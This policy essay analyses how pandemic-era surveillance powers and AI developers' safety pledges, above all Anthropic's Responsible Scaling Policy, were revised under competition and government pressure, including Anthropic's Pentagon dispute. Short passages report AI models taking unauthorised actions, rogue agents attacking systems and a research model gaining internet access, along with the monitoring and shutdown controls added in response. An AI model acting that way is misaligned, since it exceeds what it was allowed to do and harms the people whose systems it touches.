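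The police had made no pandemic promise, though the case is often listed among the broken ones. They used an existing general surveillance tool to enforce a health rule, which is the reverse of a health tool coming to be used for policing. The emergency made it normal for officers to stop and photograph people not suspected of any crime. Hyderabad's police commissioner, C. V. Anand, defended the technology as necessary for attracting investment and said residents supported it wholeheartedly.

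Masood's suit mattered partly because India had no data protection law he could rely on. Parliament passed one in August 2023, and the government published the implementing rules in November 2025. The act lets the central government exempt state agencies on grounds such as security and public order, so it may do little for someone in Masood's position. A constitutional ruling on privacy would bind the police more firmly than the act does.

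### Powers that outlasted the systems

Legal powers have been the most durable part of the pandemic systems, mainly because many of them were never temporary. South Korea's tracing law from the MERS outbreak and the English regulations behind the COPI notices are still in force, so neither country would need emergency legislation to restart its system. The NHS also now has a permanent data platform that could receive any data shared under a future notice.

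South Korea also kept adding technology as its tracing programme wound down. In December 2021 the government announced a pilot in the city of Bucheon that would use facial recognition and thousands of street cameras to follow infected people. By March 2022 the country had stopped tracing the contacts of vaccinated people, and the pilot was reportedly behind schedule. Chang Yeo-Kyung, director of South Korea's Institute for Digital Rights, told Bacchi that once a large system exists it is difficult to fix fundamentally, "even if a problem is found afterwards".

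Official inquiries have mostly focused on the opposite failure, that governments lacked data when they needed it. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, recommended that the British governments set up ways to collect, analyse and securely share data quickly before the next pandemic, and test them in exercises. This is a sensible response to the confusion of early 2020. It also gives ministers a chance they did not have then, to decide before an emergency begins who may use the data and when those users must delete it.

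Australia's inquiry, which reported that October, focused more on public consent. It concluded that the pandemic had eroded trust in government and that people were unlikely to accept many of the same measures again.

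## 2023 to 2026: AI developers' safety pledges under competition

Most of the pandemic promises came under strain because a police force or a health service wanted data that already existed, whereas AI developers' safety pledges come under strain because rivals are building the same technology. A company that holds back a model until its safeguards are ready gives those rivals time to overtake it. Unlike an official emergency, which can end on a set day, this competition has no fixed end. Since 2023 the leading developers have published conditions under which they would hold back a model despite this pressure, and they have rewritten those conditions several times.

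### What a frontier safety framework promises

Such a document is usually called a frontier safety framework, and its core is a conditional promise. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. Once a model has the capability, the developer promises to apply certain safeguards, or to stop if they are not ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found conditions for halting development and deployment in all three policies it covered. All three developers also kept the option to update their policies as they learned more.

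Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. These frameworks are mostly promises. Each company writes its own rules, decides whether it has followed them and can change them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on the frameworks, but Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet its legal duties and still describes its main policy as voluntary.

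### The pause commitment and its exceptions

That main policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

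Anthropic's 2023 policy had one narrow exception for competition. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent the catastrophe. This is close to the test in human rights law for suspending obligations in an emergency.

Version 2, in October 2024, made the exception much easier to use by dropping the requirements that the rival be malicious and the catastrophe imminent. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make the case to the US government for regulation.

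The new exception was in a footnote, while the opening promise still sounded absolute. Williams and Freund write that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. People had similarly overlooked the caveat in the privacy policy of Western Australia's check-in app.

### How Anthropic followed the early versions

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its safety policy after a year and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to show the safety margin it had promised. These were technically overrides, but they were minor, and the public knows about them because the company disclosed them. Anthropic then relaxed some of the rules, for instance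 extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

A harder test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would give serious help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with ASL-3 protections, including classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content) and tighter security against theft. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, has stressed how much effort these protections took. Anthropic therefore kept this part of its commitment even though doing so was difficult.

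Anthropic had, however, made the standard easier to meet shortly before the release. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, having previously excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The reasoning is plausible, but a standard constrains a developer much less if the developer can revise it a week before it applies.

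### Version 3.0 and the collective-action argument

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards moved into the second group, including security at roughly RAND Security Level 4, a standard intended to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic would advocate these measures but no longer commit to adopting them alone, and it dropped the promise to pause.

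Its stated reason was competition between developers. (Its dispute with the Pentagon in the same period concerned other commitments.) It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company cannot make the world safe by behaving well. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. In its view, a pause by one developer could therefore leave the world less safe than no pause.

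Every leading developer, including the least careful one, can make the same argument against pausing alone. If all of them accept it, nobody pauses, even when all would prefer a general pause to a race. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Downs and colleagues' model of tariff cuts has much the same structure. In that model, each state can keep its promise without losing out only if the other does too.

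The argument also assumes that a pause would not influence anyone else. Williams and Freund think it might have, because giving up revenue over a danger would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, which could have pushed governments to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that good practices spread by example. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's safety measures to attract staff and customers. If that works for testing and security, it might work to some extent for pausing, although rivals would have less reason to copy a pause because it costs far more.

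Anthropic wrote that the situation in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. By that account, the company gave up its promise to pause before keeping it had required any sacrifice. The commitment counts as revised because Anthropic changed it publicly without first breaking it, and its central part was still untested.

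But the policy may have been close to being tested. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the policy's first threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to publish a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it did not remove the threshold simply to avoid that work.

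Karnofsky expected the change to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay published the same day, he acknowledged that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair description of version 2 but a generous one of version 1, whose exception covered only an extreme emergency.

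### What Anthropic kept, and what GovAI made of it

Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in use. It committed to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors did. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures.

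Anthropic added two kinds of publication. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments".

Williams and Freund were hostile to the new policy at first but later warmed to it. They worried mainly that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model whose risks were unacceptable. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while the reaction will be much milder if Anthropic admits to high risk in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would copy the retreat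 without adopting the new reports.

They thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models. They added that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, the company should have been lobbying harder for it. Anthropic would also still be setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact.

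Defenders of the change argue that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception in the footnote, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment nobody will follow. Anthropic similarly said that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

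The honesty argument for the change is good, as it was for Singapore's police exception. But it assumes that Anthropic would not have paused, which Williams and Freund already believed. For anyone who thought the company might have paused, the change removed a real protection. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors who fund expensive training would not tolerate limits on their returns.

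### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic amended the policy four times in the next five months. In version 3.1, in April, it confirmed that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if no rule required it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026.

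| Version | Date | Promise to stop | What depended on competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The same | Lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Stronger safeguards if rivals have them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
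| 3.4 | July 2026 | No general promise, but freedom to pause | The same as version 3.0 |

Much of the rewriting concerned the threshold for automated AI research, the point at which AI speeds up its own development so much that every other danger could arrive quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the threshold as met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

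Doubling here means two years of normal progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective computing power grows 9-fold a year (3 × 3). At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). This is much harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. The July amendment also excluded cases where AI greatly helps research but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes.

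Within months, Anthropic announced that it had determined "that we have met this threshold", in a filing with the US financial regulator on 10 November 2026 (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

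METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, so competition limited what outsiders could check as well as what the company would promise.

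Under the 2025 policy, reaching a comparable threshold would have required stronger safeguards or a pause. That rule might not have applied immediately, because it covered a model's actual abilities and the November decision rested partly on models that did not exist yet. Even so, Anthropic dropped the promise less than nine months before a situation in which it could have mattered a great deal.

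Anthropic has kept the weaker promises that replaced its earlier one fairly well. It published its August *Risk Report* (2026) six months after the first, as late as its schedule allowed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed a goal due by January 2027. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the goal was not trivial. But Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results, so Downs and colleagues' warning about easy promises applies too.

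### Competitor clauses at other companies

A competitor clause makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, had no such clause. In April 2025, OpenAI added one under which it might adjust its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The duty to tell the public is valuable, as Singapore's ten weeks of silence showed, but OpenAI decides whether the other conditions are met.

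In February 2025, Google DeepMind presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would do little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic used much the same reasoning in its version 3.0 a year later. Under Meta's framework, also from February 2025, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so even a very dangerous model would not count if it offered attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

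GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that these four companies, along with Microsoft and Amazon, all indicate that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. It calls this marginal risk, the amount of risk a model adds to some baseline. The measure is often sensible, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is freely available. But the baseline can rise with each release, so each company can correctly conclude that its next model adds little risk to what is already on the market, while the market as a whole becomes steadily more dangerous.

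Anthropic's current clauses can also require the company to do more. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match them or delay until it can. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that would be no more burdensome for Anthropic to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, though not necessarily by delaying.

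These clauses could support a race to the top, but they are hard to trigger. In a close race, no company has clear evidence of a long lead. The second clause requires evidence of how safe every rival is, and METR's experience shows how much of that evidence a developer may withhold because of its rivals. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if others fell short, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if others raise theirs. When companies know little about one another, they are likely to keep the safeguards they started with.

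### The Seoul commitments

Governments had tried to solve the problem by getting the companies to make a joint pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The agreement had no penalty for violations and no body to enforce it.

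Many signatories kept the promise to publish. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counts twelve companies with frameworks, though it describes implementation as mixed. But in July 2026, well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had published no framework and that Mistral still needed to publish a full one. Both had signed in Seoul, Z.ai as Zhipu. This was an override, because nobody had released either company from the deadline.

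The twelve published frameworks scored poorly when *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed them against 65 criteria. The paper calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would score 51 percent, almost three times the median, which was therefore below 20 percent. Since at least one competitor had already adopted each of those practices, the comparison suggests that competition did not rule out better frameworks.

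The Seoul promise to stop is harder to assess because each company sets its own limit in a document it can rewrite alone. The Seoul text makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are careless, so the competitor clauses that followed are hard to reconcile with it. However, a company can avoid an open breach by redefining the level of risk it considers intolerable.

### The review of July 2026

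The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic outside review of the retreat. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged the grades.

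The institute found that four of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". The other five companies had little to weaken. The institute recommended that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral publish a full framework, and found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

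Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The companies that had retreated from their promises again ranked above all those that had promised less, although they would have ranked last on a count of broken or weakened pledges alone.

The index has some weaknesses as evidence. The institute wants much stricter limits on AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, warned alongside the results that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator was whether a company had endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute concedes that it could not verify what companies told it. These problems affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the published policies.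 Anthropic's policies support the finding, though its earlier promise already had an exception.

### When developers did stop

Evidence collection for the index ended just before the summer of 2026, when two of the four companies paused some of their AI training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). The announcement came amid concern about attacks by rogue AI agents, which are models that take harmful actions on computer systems without permission (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

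About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. The company stopped developing new features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, so the length of the pause depended at least partly on results.

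OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it suspended both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes the changes that followed. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.

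OpenAI does not appear to have been following a written rule in either of its pauses. Its April 2025 framework requires it to halt development when a model reaches a "critical" level of capability for which the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards. The September pause instead followed a failure to contain a model, which could happen at a lower level of capability. Anthropic had no general duty to pause either, having dropped it in February.

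The same is true of Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security (Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026)). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026)). Amodei presented these steps as voluntary in an essay mainly about legislation. They came three weeks after the company decided it had met its automated research threshold, and they resemble what the abandoned promise might have required.

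None of these pauses counts as a kept commitment under the definitions used for the pandemic cases, because no commitment required them. They are still relevant to the collective-action argument, because Anthropic had said in February that it could not promise to stop alone, yet within the year both it and OpenAI stopped for weeks at a time without waiting for an industry-wide agreement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the November announcement, so investors do not always punish restraint in the way Hermle and Leicht expected.

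But these pauses were short, and a company has its own reasons to stop after a containment failure, since a model that attacks other people's systems is a legal and commercial danger as well as a safety problem. Pausing for months because a model might help terrorists, while a rival sells something similar, would do a company much more commercial harm. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no test that outsiders could use to tell when that point had come.

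A discretionary pause also leaves outsiders with little to hold the company to, because the executives who decide to stop can also decide when to resume. If a written rule required the halt, outsiders could ask whether the company had met the conditions for restarting. Anthropic's exit criteria and OpenAI's new reviews reduce this problem somewhat, though both companies apply them internally.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

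On 9 October 2026, eight days after its second pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

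The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee assigned to brief an outside evaluator can still share something he was not supposed to. Developers also have legitimate secrets, and Anthropic protected its own by restricting how much of the evidence METR could publish. But Anthropic showed METR that evidence first. If OpenAI punished staff for giving an evaluator information it needed, the evaluator itself would have known less, and so would anyone relying on its judgment of whether the company was keeping its promises. Whether that happened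 depends on what the researchers sent and what they had permission to send.

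## 2024 to 2026: government pressure on AI developers' limits on use

AI developers publish safety frameworks for how they build and release models, as well as rules for how customers may use them. Some of those usage rules once banned military work altogether. The pressure to loosen them came mainly from governments, which wanted the technology for defence and could pay well for it. OpenAI and Google loosened their rules without a public confrontation. Anthropic loosened most of its rules but refused to give up the last two, and the US government responded by declaring the company a national security risk.

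### OpenAI and Google rewrite their rules

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January the company published a shorter policy, which still prohibited developing weapons or harming people but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make its rules clearer. The news site The Intercept noticed the deletion two days later. A spokesperson then said that some national security work fitted the company's mission, such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software. OpenAI added that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work.

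That explanation makes the change hard to classify. DARPA had announced OpenAI's part in the project in August 2023, five months before OpenAI removed the ban. If the ban covered working with a military agency, OpenAI overrode its commitment before removing it. If the ban covered only fighting, OpenAI revised the commitment before doing anything it prohibited.

Google's pledge had a stronger record. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. (It also lacked some of the required security certifications,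 so the principles may have cost it less than the headline figure suggests.)

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google revised its commitment openly, but outsiders could check its projects against the old list, whereas very few projects would clearly violate the new language.

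### Anthropic's two remaining limits

Anthropic had moved some way in the same direction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on looser terms than ordinary customers, and could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

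Both limits existed only in the contract. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably never have known. Still, the Pentagon had accepted the limits and needed Anthropic's consent to remove them.

The Pentagon asked for that consent in autumn 2025, when it and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. Officials wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the Trump administration calls the post secretary of war), issued a memo giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon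 Went to War*. In a speech quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*, Hegseth said the department would not employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. Government agencies can already buy Americans' phone location data, as the CDC did in 2021, and a capable model could search it far faster than a team of analysts.

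### The meeting and the deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. that Friday, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The government did not dispute Heck's account.

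Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. In his statement, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated its product as essential to national security. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

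On Friday afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had up to six months to stop. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal.

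Anthropic's two limits therefore count as kept. They had been in force for about two years without causing trouble, so this dispute was their first test. Keeping them was potentially very expensive. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the dispute.

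### What the laws allow

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between its powers. The most familiar lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, which would not have helped a department that already had Claude. Broader powers let the president require a company to accept a contract, and let him allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have rarely used these broader powers, although the Trump and Biden administrations both used them to redirect medical supplies during COVID-19.

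Whether the act could have removed Anthropic's limits depends on what counts as a new product. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the two prohibitions was the same model on different terms, while Anthropic could reply that it had never sold such a service. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the act slightly favours the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product and the order might violate the company's freedom of speech. He also notes that the threat could work without a court test if the company gave in first.

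Hegseth carried out his other threat under two laws. The first, section 3252 of the defence procurement code, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. Duffy writes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the government had used the 2018 law publicly only once, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and had never publicly designated any company under section 3252.

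| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Notice to the company beforehand | Not required by the statute | Normally required, with an exception for urgency |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

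Neither law let Hegseth forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government eventually conceded that no statute supported this part of his announcement.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made the argument more carefully. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

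Michael also raised a practical concern, that Claude might fail during an operation because its maker disapproved. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about how the military used Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The episode is weak evidence for his concern, because Anthropic took no action to stop the use and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. Michael's stronger example was a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. That arrangement would give the company something close to a veto, though only over uses it had already ruled out.

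Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch to one. Anthropic could not have stopped the military from using another company's model for autonomous weapons. Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, but it does not explain why the government also had to label Anthropic a security risk.

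Duffy and Rozenshtein both argue that Congress should set the rules for military AI. Their position takes the democratic argument seriously but suits neither side very well. Where Congress has written no rule, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the department that wants to use the model, while Anthropic's contract left it to a company. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing mostly about who had the authority to set limits, and Congress could have settled that with a short statute.

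### OpenAI's agreement

Shortly after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Duffy reports that the company claimed to have secured every protection Anthropic had wanted, and more. OpenAI listed mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions as prohibited uses. It also described structural safeguards against those uses, which Duffy considers significant.

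Duffy's objection concerns enforcement. The next day, OpenAI published answers to common questions, including what would happen if the government broke the terms. The company said it could terminate the contract, adding, "We don't expect that to happen." Duffy argues that termination was the only way to force the government to comply, and that the government had just shown what it might do to a company that walked away.

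Amodei was harsher, calling the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He later apologised for the memo, according to *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, a post on the blog thezvi. He was describing a direct rival on the day Anthropic lost the government's business, and Anthropic's own contract had much the same weakness, since the company could neither see nor block a forbidden use.

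OpenAI's limits are best classed as untested, because there is no public sign that the Pentagon has asked for a prohibited use and been refused. Such a request would probably be classified, so outsiders might not learn of it for years.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law had its own route for appeals. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

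Lin found that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The government's account of the danger had also changed. In a statement of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin observed that any software supplier could make such changes, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it.

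In the judge's view, Anthropic differed only in having criticised the department publicly. Michael's memo justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She also noted that agencies including NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model that April, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, but agencies could still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

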